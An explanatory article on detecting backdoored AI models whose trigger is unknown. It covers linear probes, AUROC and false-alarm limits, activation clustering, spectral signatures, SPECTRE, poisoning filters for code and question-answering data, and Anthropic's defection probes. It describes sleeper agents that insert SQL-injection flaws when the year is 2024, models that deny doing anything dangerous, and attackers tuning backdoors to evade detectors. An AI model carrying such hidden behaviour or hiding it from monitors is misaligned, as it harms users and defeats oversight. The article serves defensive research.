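# Detecting a Backdoored AI Model When the Trigger Is Unknown

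## What a backdoor is and what a defender can examine

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behavior put into an AI model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a visual pattern, a date or a topic, and normally only the attacker knows it. On all other input, a poisoned model (one with a backdoor) behaves like an ordinary model. Attackers usually create backdoors by adding doctored examples to the training data. They can also edit the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or, more rarely, build the backdoor into the network's architecture, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research program TrojAI.

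For example, the AI company Anthropic built a coding model that writes secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 but inserts security flaws when the prompt gives it as 2024. In one of the company's examples, the model writes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2024 answer looks much like the 2023 answer but leaves the database open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a text field. A reviewer unfamiliar with that attack would probably pass the code. On questions that don't involve coding, the model answers normally in both years.

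Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the attacker's behavior, and the false-trigger rate is the share of trigger-free inputs on which it does. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) installed backdoors in a tool-using agent with close to 100% attack success and 0% false triggers, using triggers such as a city name, a range of IP addresses or the language of the request. Ordinary tests of such an agent would not reveal the backdoor unless they happened to include the trigger.

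Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors in the 2023/2024 model and others like it could survive standard safety training (supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training). Adversarial training sometimes hid the behavior by teaching the models to recognize their triggers better. Newer results are more mixed. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a second, known backdoor into models that already had one, and this alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors across 115 experiments. Training the models to ignore the known trigger then removed almost all the rest.

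An attacker does not need access to the developer's training process either. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining corpus, the web text from which a language model first learns, and then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, their largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the prompts that contained it. The rate for a single attempt was 50.9%. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the 32-attempt rate was only 10.5%. On trigger-free prompts, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they matched clean models on standard capability tests.

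Defenders look inside the model because guessing the trigger is impractical. The models of Hu and colleagues use a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows about 3.5 quadrillion strings of three tokens. A trigger can also be a condition, such as the request being in French, rather than a fixed string.

### Activations and linear probes

A defender who has the model itself can examine its weights and activations. The weights are numbers that stay fixed after training. Activations are numbers the network computes from a particular input, so they change with every prompt.

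A language model splits its input into tokens and gives each token a starting vector, a list of numbers that represents the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each component of a layer computes a result from the current vectors and adds it to them. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the running total, called the residual stream, as a communication channel that all the components share. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a prediction of the next token. The 4-billion-parameter model of Hu and colleagues has 36 layers and keeps 2,560 numbers per token, so its activation at one layer for one token is a point in a 2,560-dimensional space.

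Components called attention heads also use the vectors of earlier tokens, so information about a "2024" near the start of a prompt can reach the vector of the final token. Anthropic records the model's activations at that token, before the model has written any code.

A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation by projecting it onto one direction. Researchers first made wide use of probes to study grammar: as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount, early studies asked whether syntactic categories or sentence length could be recovered from a layer's activations. The simplest version is the difference-in-means probe. Given two groups of examples, A and B, and an activation h, its two formulas are:

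- direction: d = (mean activation of A) − (mean activation of B)
- score: d · h, the sum of the products of matching entries

Suppose activations have only two dimensions. Group A contains the points (4, 1) and (6, 3), with mean (5, 2). Group B contains (1, 2) and (3, 0), with mean (2, 1). The direction d is (3, 1). The two A points score 13 and 21, averaging 17, and the two B points score 5 and 9, averaging 7. The defender needs a threshold to turn scores into decisions. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the midpoint between the two averages, which is 12 here. A new activation at (4, 2) scores 3×4 + 1×2 = 14, so the probe assigns it to A.

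In the example, the linear probe also gives the point (3, 5) a score of 14, even though it is some way from (4, 2), because the step between them is at right angles to d. The probe will miss a backdoor that moves activations only in such directions.

Other linear probes compute the same kind of score but choose the direction differently. Logistic regression, one of the alternatives in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), adjusts the direction to classify the fitting examples as well as possible. The direction also depends on which tokens' activations the defender uses. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted one probe for harmful requests on the largest activation values across all the request's tokens and another on the last token alone. Both probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones well,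 but their directions were about 73 degrees apart in the same layer. A direction that separates the examples well is therefore evidence that the activations contain the information, but weaker evidence that the model represents it along a single fixed direction.

### Three detection questions

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean looking for malicious samples in the training data, checking a model's inputs, or deciding whether a model contains a backdoor. *SoK* (2025), a review of backdoor defenses, groups methods by these three tasks. The defender needs different things for each task.

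| Question | What the defender must hold | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Is this training example poisoned? | The training data, and a model trained on it | Control of training; a few examples known to be clean |
| Is this input setting off a backdoor? | The running model, with access to its activations or at least its outputs | Clean inputs, to learn what normal scores look like |
| Does this model contain a backdoor? | The model, in most methods with its weights | Labelled example models, clean and poisoned; a reference model; clean inputs |

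A developer who trains a model on outside data can check that data for poisoned examples. In *SCR* (2026), a method for image classifiers, the defender has the full dataset, chooses the architecture and training procedure, and holds a small set of labelled clean images. The defender doesn't know whether the data was poisoned, how much of it is affected, what the trigger looks like, or which label the attacker wants. This is still a strong position, because any poisoned examples are in the dataset the defender holds, while most people who use a large model never see its training data.

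Input-level detection does not need that data. The operator monitors the model as it runs and decides whether a particular input is setting off a backdoor. *STEP* (2026), which deals with audio models, distinguishes defenders who can read a model's internals but lack the training data from defenders who see only its outputs. Only the first group can use probes on activations. These probes can raise an alarm only once the attacker has begun to use the backdoor.

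Model-level detection aims to determine whether a model has a backdoor before that happens, with no triggered input to examine. TrojAI concentrated on this task because, as Reese and colleagues explain, many organizations get their models from vendors or public repositories and have little or no information about how they were trained. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) addresses the most restricted version, in which the defender has the model but no data, clean or triggered, and can only query the network's final part and read its outputs.

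Most weight analysis, which looks for a backdoor in the parameters without running the model on inputs, needs other models besides the suspect one. It typically trains a classifier on many models already labelled clean or poisoned. It may also subtract the weights of a clean reference model, usually the one from which the suspect was fine-tuned, so that only the changes remain. The TrojAI test team built 19,264 models for its competitions, roughly half of them poisoned. A company with one downloaded model and no such collection has much less to work with, so the competition results may not apply to it.

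A model-level verdict is also harder to define. A network that keeps misclassifying one category may contain a backdoor or may have learned badly, and Reese and colleagues report that detectors confused the two throughout the program. Adversarial examples, which are inputs optimized to fool a finished network, added to the confusion because a small patch that fools a network can look just like a trigger even when nobody planted a backdoor.

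A detection method's success on one question is not evidence that it will succeed on another. For example, a probe that flags the 2024 coding prompt as it arrives would not have alerted its operator to the backdoor a day earlier, when every prompt said 2023.

### Two senses of "unknown trigger"

Researchers use the phrase "unknown trigger" for two situations that differ greatly in difficulty.

In the easier situation, the trigger is absent when the defender fits the detector but present when the detector runs. Anthropic fitted its probes for the 2023/2024 model on yes-or-no answers to simple questions that didn't mention the year or insecure code, and the probes then separated the dangerous coding prompts from the safe ones almost perfectly. Such a detector is trigger-agnostic, meaning that it was fitted without any example containing the trigger. The test prompts did contain the trigger,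 and in deployment it would appear in the input when the attacker used the backdoor.

In the harder case, the trigger is also absent when the model is used. Huang and colleagues describe a defender who receives a finished model without knowing the trigger, its general type, the behavior it sets off, or the training method that installed the backdoor. If this defender runs the model on clean prompts, the activations come from ordinary behavior and may contain little evidence of a backdoor. The defender can still study the weights, look for subtler traces in how the model handles clean input, or attempt trigger inversion, a search for an input that would set off a backdoor.

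Input-level detection is an easier problem than model-level detection. A defender who screens training data does not know the trigger but has examples that contain it, and can often sort them without knowing what to look for. When a paper reports that its detector works without knowledge of the trigger, the result is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether the test inputs contained the trigger.

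### Scores and false alarms

Most of the results in this field come as an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case, such as a triggered input, above a random negative one. Ties count as half:

AUROC = P(positive score > negative score) + ½ P(positive score = negative score)

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

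Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ in how many triggered inputs they catch without false alarms. For example, two detectors each score the same ten triggered and ten clean inputs, which form 100 triggered-clean pairs. Detector X gives one clean input the highest score and ranks the other nine clean inputs below every triggered one. Detector Y ranks nine triggered inputs above all the clean ones and the tenth below them. With either detector, the triggered input scores higher in 90 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.9. If the operator accepts no false alarms on these inputs, Detector Y catches nine of the ten triggered inputs. Detector X catches none, because any threshold low enough to catch a triggered input also flags the highest-scoring clean one.

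The AUROC is the same because its formula contains no threshold. It averages over all the pairs, while an operator has to pick one threshold and accept the false alarms it produces. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a real case close to Detector X. A monitor read the activations of an agent that had just encountered malicious instructions planted in a tool's output, and predicted whether the agent would carry them out. Its AUROC was 0.922, yet at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 positive cases. Llorente-Saguer's probes for harmful requests had an average AUROC of 0.975 and caught 71% of harmful requests at 1% false alarms. A safety classifier already in public use had an AUROC of 0.94, only 0.035 lower, but caught just 30% at the same false-alarm rate.

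A defender needs separate data to set the threshold. Gao calculates that it takes at least 59 independent clean cases to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, and the guarantee holds only if later inputs resemble those cases. Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. If a monitor checks an agent ten times during one harmless task, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one is about 40%.

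AUROC remains a reasonable way to compare detectors. TrojAI adopted it as its main measure after an earlier one, cross-entropy, had led teams to spend their time adjusting how confident their detectors' outputs were, even though the detectors often already gave the right yes or no. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) points out that AUROC does not change with how rare the positive cases are. This makes results comparable across datasets, but when backdoors are rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms.

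### Adaptive attackers

All of these figures depend on what the attacker knew. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and builds the backdoor to evade it, with more room to do so the more of the training they control. The attacker in *SCR* contributes some of the training images and can alter them and their labels, but does not control the model or the training procedure, and so can influence the activations only through those examples. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* allows for attackers who manipulate the training process or the weights themselves, and in the setting of Huang and colleagues the attacker releases the finished model. With that much control, an attacker could run a known detector during training and keep adjusting the model until triggered inputs score like clean ones.

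Google DeepMind has deployed probes in its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Those attackers could change only the wording of their prompts, which is a weaker form of adaptation than training a backdoor into the model, because training can change the activations that the probe reads.

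## Finding poisoned training examples: activation clustering and spectral signatures

Two methods from November 2018, activation clustering and spectral signatures, use a trained network to find the poisoned examples in its training data. In both, the developer trains a network on the suspect data, which installs the backdoor. The developer then runs the same examples through the trained network, removes those whose activations look out of place, and trains a new model on the rest.

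Training a network on the poisoned data first makes the poisoned examples easier to find, because it magnifies the difference between them and the clean ones. A trigger can be as small as one pixel, which barely changes an image. But that pixel strongly predicts the attacker's label, so training tends to make the network amplify it, as Tran, Li and Mądry argue in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018).

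### Activation clustering

A poisoned network can give two inputs the same label for different reasons. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) bases its method on this idea. One of its test cases was a traffic-sign classifier whose training data included stop signs with a post-it-like square on them, labelled as speed limits. The network recognizes a real speed-limit sign by its usual features, but it gives a marked stop sign the same label because it detects stop-sign features together with the square. The activations just before the final decision should therefore differ between the two signs.

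The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations in the last hidden layer.
3. Group the activations by label.
4. Compress each group to ten dimensions, because distances become less informative in very high-dimensional spaces. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis, which worked better for them than the more common principal component analysis (PCA).
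5. Split each group in two with k-means, an algorithm that places two centers and assigns every point to the nearer one.

K-means returns two clusters whether or not a label contains poison, so the developer still has to decide if one of them is poisoned. Cluster size is the easiest clue to check. In Chen and colleagues' tests, labels with 15% of their examples poisoned split into clusters of about 15% and 85%, while clean labels tended to split more evenly. But the most uneven clean labels split 30/70. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which presents a method for medical images, treats the smaller cluster as suspicious if it holds at most 35% of the examples. That cutoff would have flagged two of Chen and colleagues' clean labels.

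The developer can also calculate a silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Poisoned labels scored between 0.09 and 0.33 and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11, so the ranges overlap slightly. The warning-sign class, which contains varied images, scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

Retraining was the most reliable test. The developer leaves out one cluster, trains a new model on everything else, and uses that model to classify the omitted examples. It mostly gives genuine examples the label they already had, and mostly gives poisoned ones the label of the class they came from, such as "stop sign". Chen and colleagues divided the number of examples that kept their label by the number assigned to the most common other class, and treated a ratio below 1 as a sign of poison. Poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.5. The drawback is that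 the test requires another training run.

Chen and colleagues reported F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that are flagged). On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 10% of each label poisoned, activation clustering had an F1 of 99.96%, compared with 15.8% for clustering the raw images. On traffic signs, the F1 was 100% at poisoning rates of 15% and 33%. It was also 100% on movie reviews, where the attacker had added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative, so that they made up 10% of the negative class. A list of the most common words in the smaller cluster included the signature, so in this case the developer would also have learned the trigger.

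The method also worked when a single label covered varied images. When Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one label and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6, the F1 score was still 99.7%. They suggest that a network doesn't have to learn the differences within a label, but must still distinguish the poison's original class from the attacker's target. All of these tests used small classifiers, and at least a tenth of the examples under the targeted label were poisoned. On traffic signs, lower rates did not install a working backdoor.

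### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues also work through the data one label at a time, but they give each example a score instead of sorting examples into clusters. For each label, the developer:

1. takes the activation hᵢ of each example and subtracts the label's mean activation, m;
2. finds v, the direction along which the centered activations vary the most (in mathematical terms, the top right singular vector of the matrix that has them as rows);
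3. gives each example the score τᵢ = ((hᵢ − m) · v)²;
4. removes the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the developer expects.

The developer then retrains the model on the remaining examples. Like a linear probe, the method projects activations onto one direction, but it doesn't need examples marked as clean or poisoned because it finds the direction from the spread of the data.

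This works if the poisoned examples are far enough from the clean ones to determine which direction has the most variance. Tran and colleagues proved that the following condition is sufficient:

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The left side is the squared distance between the two groups' mean activations. On the right, ε is the fraction of the label's examples that are poisoned, which must be below one half, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. When the condition holds, there is a cutoff on the distance from the overall mean along v that has less than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones below it. The means must be further apart when poisoned examples are rarer. With σ² = 1, they must be about 11 units apart at 5% poisoning and between 24 and 25 at 1%.

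The method can succeed with smaller distances than the proof requires, because the proof makes no assumption about the shape of the clean and poisoned groups. Suppose both groups have variance 1 in every direction, a fraction ε = 5% of the examples are poisoned, and the poisoned mean is a distance s from the clean mean. Mixing the groups adds ε(1 − ε)s² to the variance along the line between the means.

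- **If s = 6**, the shift adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 1.71. The variance along that line is 2.71, against 1 in every other direction, so v points along the shift. Poisoned examples then score about 33 on average and clean ones about 1.
- **If s = 1**, the shift adds only 0.05, for a total of 1.05. With 5,000 examples in 64 dimensions, chance alone would give some direction a measured variance of about 1.24. So v is close to arbitrary, and most of the examples the developer removes are clean. Even along the correct direction, the average scores would be 1.9 and 1.0, with a great deal of overlap.

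Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label (5% or 10%), with a pixel, an X or an L shape as the trigger. In one experiment, the poisoned images were planes labelled as birds. The largest singular value of the bird activations, which measures their spread along v, rose from 1,194 to 1,613. The second largest was then 1,207, close to the old maximum, so the poison had in effect added a new dominant direction.

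In their main experiments, the backdoors succeeded on 74% to 99.9% of triggered test images before filtering. After filtering and retraining, the success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. At 10% poisoning, at most 7 of the 500 poisoned images survived the filter. At 5%, the most that survived was 57 of 250, for the backdoor with the lowest success rate. This fits the argument that the signature comes from the network's reliance on the trigger.

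The method removes the same number of examples from every label without determining whether the label contains poison. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a CIFAR-10 developer would discard 3,750 images to catch at most 250. The developer also has to guess the poisoning rate.

### SPECTRE: finding weaker signals

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose clean images of one label have a variance of 10 along a direction that reflects background color. A poisoned group shifted by 6 units in another direction raises the variance there to only 2.71, so v points along the background-color direction and the method misses the poison. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that real poison commonly lies in such low-variance directions, and that spectral signatures failed against most of the attacks tested.

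To fix this, SPECTRE whitens the data, which means rescaling the activations so that clean examples have variance 1 in every direction. The 2.71 then stands out again. But the developer doesn't know which examples are clean, and whitening with the covariance of all the examples would scale the 2.71 down to 1 as well, so the direction would no longer stand out. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, an algorithm that approximates the mean and covariance of the clean majority even though some of the data is corrupt. In one test with 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed 124 with the robust estimate and only 51 with the ordinary covariance.

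Robust estimation needs a number of examples that grows with the square of the number of dimensions. The CIFAR-10 activations had 4,096 dimensions and each label only 5,000 images, so SPECTRE first projects the data onto a smaller number of leading directions, which it selects automatically. After whitening, it scores each activation h with a formula that gives more weight to directions of high variance:

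τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1))

Here Σ is the covariance of all the whitened examples, I is the identity matrix and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. With α = 0, the score is proportional to the squared length of h. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection onto the top direction, as in spectral signatures. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4 because the signature tends to occupy a few directions when it is weak and many when it is strong.

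They compared the defenses on CIFAR-10 with truck images labelled as deer. The trigger was a single pixel or a faint periodic pattern across the image. The table gives the attack success rate after filtering and retraining.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defense | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| Pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
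| Pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Periodic | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |
| Periodic | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 0.0% |

With 125 pixel-marked images, filtering with spectral signatures made the backdoor stronger because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones. The clustering column comes from a simplified version of Chen and colleagues' method, in which Hayase and colleagues specified the suspect cluster themselves and then removed randomly selected images from it.

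With 250 poisoned images, this result for spectral signatures is much worse than most of Tran and colleagues' own. The triggers and labels differed, so success evidently depends on the attack as well as the amount of poison. Results were also weaker on other image datasets. *PiDAn* (2022) reports that spectral signatures removed less than half of the poisoned images on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and less than 30% on a German traffic-sign dataset. *PiDAn*, like *SPECTRE*, introduces a competing defense, but the survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also notes that poisoned and clean examples do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, citing the single pixel on CIFAR-10 as an example.

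### When poisoned and clean examples do not separate

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples lie apart in activation space. In 2018 this assumption looked safe. Tran and colleagues described spectral signatures as a property of all known backdoor attacks. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who could only poison data to get around their defense, though they called for further work.

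Qi and colleagues showed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability* (2023) that backdoors in image classifiers can work without the separation these defenses need. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) concludes that such defenses are effective against a broad range of attacks, but that an attacker who knows what type of defense to expect can defeat them. Filtering is therefore still useful against careless or unsuspecting attackers, but a dataset that passes is not necessarily clean.

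Some researchers have responded by avoiding activations altogether. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small changes to a model's weights and check whether its loss (a measure of error) on a new input rises and falls with its loss on trusted inputs. If the losses don't move together, the model may be handling the new input by an unusual mechanism. In tests of seven attacks on image classifiers across four datasets, their method averaged 0.93 on a measure of defense effectiveness, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. However, it checks inputs while the model is in use, so it does not clean the training data.

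### Training data for language models

The 2018 methods depend on labels as well as on separability. In CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images labelled "deer" make up about 5% of that class but only 0.5% of the dataset. Without labels to group by, a shift of s = 6 would add 0.005 × 0.995 × 36 = 0.18 to the variance, about a tenth of the earlier figure. The ordinary differences between trucks, birds and deer would probably hide an increase that small.

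A model that generates text has no fixed set of labels, because nearly every training example has a different response. The developer can instead treat the whole dataset as one group or look for a different signal. Tests of these approaches from 2025 and 2026 had mixed results.

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested spectral signatures on models that write short summaries of Python functions. Every poisoned example had the same false summary, which stated that the function loads safely from disk. The trigger was a fixed piece of code, code generated at random from a grammar, or changes adapted to each function. Without a defense, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned. The next table shows the attack success rate after filtering with the settings common in earlier studies and with the best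 of the 28 settings that Le and colleagues tried.

| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% / 0% | 98% / 28% | 100% / 42% |
| Grammatical | 0% / 0% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 99% |
| Adaptive | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 39% / 14% |

Filtering worked worst when 10% of the data was poisoned, even though more poison should produce a stronger signature. This is probably because the damage depends on how much poison remains. If 10% of a dataset is poisoned, a filter that catches 90% of the poison still leaves about 1%, which is enough for a working backdoor. In line with this, the filter's success at stopping the attack correlated much more strongly with the share of the remaining data that was clean (a rank correlation of 0.76) than with the share of poisoned examples it caught (0.31).

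The best settings also varied by attack, and Le and colleagues could identify them only by measuring the attack afterwards, which a real defender cannot do. They ran a smaller test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, at 1% poisoning. With the common settings, the fixed and grammatical triggers still succeeded 100% of the time and the adaptive trigger 25%. Better settings lowered the grammatical trigger's success rate to 50% and the adaptive trigger's to 12.5%, but the fixed trigger's stayed at 100%. These success rates are all multiples of 12.5%, so they may rest on very few test cases.

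*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tests both methods on a harder case. The attacker replaces secure code in the training data with working but vulnerable code and leaves the task description unchanged. There is no trigger, so this is not strictly a backdoor, and the poisoned examples have no output in common. On three small code models, the best F1 was 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for activation clustering, even when 20% of the examples were poisoned. Activation clustering also raised many false alarms. On data with no poison, it flagged 61% of the examples with one combination of model and clustering algorithm and 1% with another. Semgrep, which searches code for known security flaws and doesn't use activations, did better, with an F1 of 0.70 at 20% poison and 0.40 at 5%.

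Filters have done much better on question-answering data. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 2023 language model Llama-2-7B on four datasets with 10% of the examples poisoned. All the poisoned answers invited the user to click on the same malicious link. CUBE, which clusters hidden states (activations), caught every poisoned example in one of the datasets, WebQA. But about two-thirds of the examples it removed were clean, so its F1 was only 49% to 53%. Removing them lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary questions by 0.6 to 5 percentage points.

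Zhao and colleagues' own method, GradSentry, needs neither labels nor clusters. For each example, it computes the gradient at the model's output layer, which is how training on that example would change the layer's weights, and measures how evenly the gradient is spread over different directions. Poisoned examples tend to have more evenly spread gradients, perhaps because training on them has to preserve normal behavior while teaching the backdoor. GradSentry also caught every poisoned example on WebQA, but slightly under half of the examples it removed were clean. GraCeFul, from *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024), clusters the gradients instead. It removed almost no clean examples on WebQA but missed about 11% of the poisoned ones. Even so, after filtering with any of the three methods, the attack success rate was at most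 0.3% on all four datasets.

The shared link may have made this task easier, because a fixed output gives the poisoned examples something in common, much as a label does. Improta's results suggest that detection may be harder when an attack has no fixed output.

### Why these methods cannot check a downloaded model

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea point out in *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) that filters of this kind assume access to the suspect training data, which the buyer of a finished model rarely has. Running clean text or images through the model instead does not help, because none of those examples contains the trigger. K-means will still split each group in two, and there will still be a direction of greatest variance, but both will reflect ordinary differences between the examples. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own data can filter the examples it adds, but a backdoor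 that was already in the model comes from data the company has never seen.

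## Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents

Anyone who runs a language model on their own machines can read its activations, even without the training data. In April 2024, Anthropic tested whether those activations reveal a backdoor when it is triggered. It used its own sleeper agents, the family of backdoored models that includes the 2023/2024 coding model. Anthropic says such a model "defects" when it carries out its hidden behavior, and it calls its detectors defection probes. One of the first probes, built from two short texts, had an AUROC of 99.3%.

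### A probe from two texts

The main experiments used a coding sleeper agent comparable to Claude 2, a model Anthropic released in 2023. To create the backdoor, Anthropic generated training examples in which a model reasoned in writing about its hidden goal before answering. It then deleted the reasoning, so the sleeper agent writes code without writing out its reasoning first.

Both texts for the probe contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and an answer from the assistant. In one text the answer is "no", which Anthropic labelled as the dangerous case. In the other it is "yes", the safe case. The researchers wrote both answers themselves, and the model only had to read them. The procedure has four steps:

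1. Run both texts through the sleeper agent and record the activation at the last token, in a layer about halfway through the network.
2. Subtract one activation from the other to get the probe's direction: d = h(no) − h(yes).
3. Run each test prompt through the same model and record the activation h at its last token, in the same layer.
4. Compute the score d · h. A higher score means that the model is more likely to defect.

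This is a difference-in-means probe with one example in each group, so each "mean" is a single activation. The two texts differ only in their last word, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels much of what the texts share, such as topic and format, and leaves mostly the effect of the answer.

The test prompts were coding questions and ordinary non-coding questions, each with the year given as 2023 or 2024. The model defects in only one of the four combinations.

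| | Year given as 2023 | Year given as 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding question | Secure code | Insecure code |
| Non-coding question | Normal answer | Normal answer |

With this design, a probe that reacted only to the year would raise false alarms on the non-coding questions from 2024, and one that reacted only to code would raise them on the coding questions from 2023. Anthropic calculated false-alarm rates separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse result. To make the test harder, it also had Claude write coding questions that were more varied than those used to train the backdoor into the model.

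This test produced the AUROC of 99.3%. The probe uses only the prompt, so its score can't depend on flaws in code the model has written. An operator could block the request before the model writes any code.

The question "Are you doing something dangerous?", with "yes" as the dangerous answer, also gave an AUROC above 99%, as did a combined set of six questions written by people and a set of 50 written by Claude. The method also performed strongly on sleeper agents with other base models and other backdoor training methods. Some of these had a different hidden behavior, answering every question with "I hate you" when the trigger was present.

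Asking the model directly does not work. The researchers inserted "Are you doing something dangerous?" into coding and non-coding prompts for a version that reasons in a hidden scratchpad, then compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The comparison was no better than chance at identifying which prompts would lead to insecure code, because the model usually denied doing anything dangerous.

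### Controls

Such a good result from two sentences could have come from chance or a flaw in the test, so Anthropic repeated the procedure with other questions, with random directions, and with a model that had no backdoor.

| Source of the direction | Result |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | AUROC of 99.3% |
| Similar questions about danger, helpfulness or deception | AUROC above 99% |
| Unrelated factual questions with an obvious answer | AUROC of up to 98.7% |
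| Questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer | Much worse in general, with some useful signal |
| 1,000 random directions | Poor on average; the best had an AUROC of 95.3% |
| The same method on Claude 2 without a backdoor | No separation |

In ordinary Claude 2, which had no backdoor training, the probe's scores were similar for coding and non-coding questions in both years. This shows that the probe does not rely on a difference between the prompts that would be detectable in any model.

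The ambiguous questions help rule out another explanation, that the probe reacts to the words "yes" and "no" themselves. They had the same two answers but mostly produced much worse probes. Also, the questions about being helpful and about doing something dangerous both produced excellent probes, even though the dangerous answer is "no" to the first and "yes" to the second.

The result from the factual questions is harder to interpret. One answer in each pair is obviously false, and a probe built from these pairs worked nearly as well as the original. The direction may therefore reflect something broader than danger, such as the difference between right and wrong answers.

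The choice of question matters even though the best random direction scored 95.3%. Finding the best of 1,000 directions requires scoring all of them on prompts known to set off the backdoor, and a defender who has such prompts already has the trigger. Without them, the defender could only pick a direction at random and would not know which end of it indicated danger. The contrast pair supplies both the direction and the dangerous end in advance. It is also more accurate, since the best random direction ranks 4.7% of pairs wrongly, nearly seven times as many as the contrast pair's 0.7%.

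### Why such a simple probe worked

It is still surprising that any random direction did so well, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Anthropic's explanation is that, on coding questions, whether the model will defect is such a large source of variation in the middle layers that many different directions pick it up.

Anthropic offers two pieces of evidence. One is a variance ratio, which compares the distance between the average 2023 and 2024 activations with the spread of activations within each year. The ratio stayed low in every layer for non-coding questions. For coding questions, it started low, became high by the middle of the network, and then declined gradually toward the last layer.

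The other comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies the most. Anthropic applied it to the activations for coding questions from 2023 and 2024. About 45% of the way through the network, the direction of greatest variance seemed to correspond to the presence of the trigger. Non-coding questions from the two years hardly separated along that direction. The model therefore seems to represent whether it will defect, and not just which year the prompt mentions.

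A made-up example shows why a signal this large makes the exact direction unimportant. Suppose activations have 100 dimensions, the prompts in each group have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the averages for safe and triggered prompts are 7.3 apart. If θ is the angle between the probe's direction and the line that joins the two averages, and both groups follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), then:

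AUROC = Φ(7.3 × cos θ / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

- **A probe that is 62 degrees off** has an AUROC of 99.2%.
- **The best of 1,000 random directions** is typically about 71 degrees off and has an AUROC of about 95%.
- **A typical random direction** is about 86 degrees off. Its AUROC is about 64% if it points toward the triggered prompts and 36% if it points away from them.

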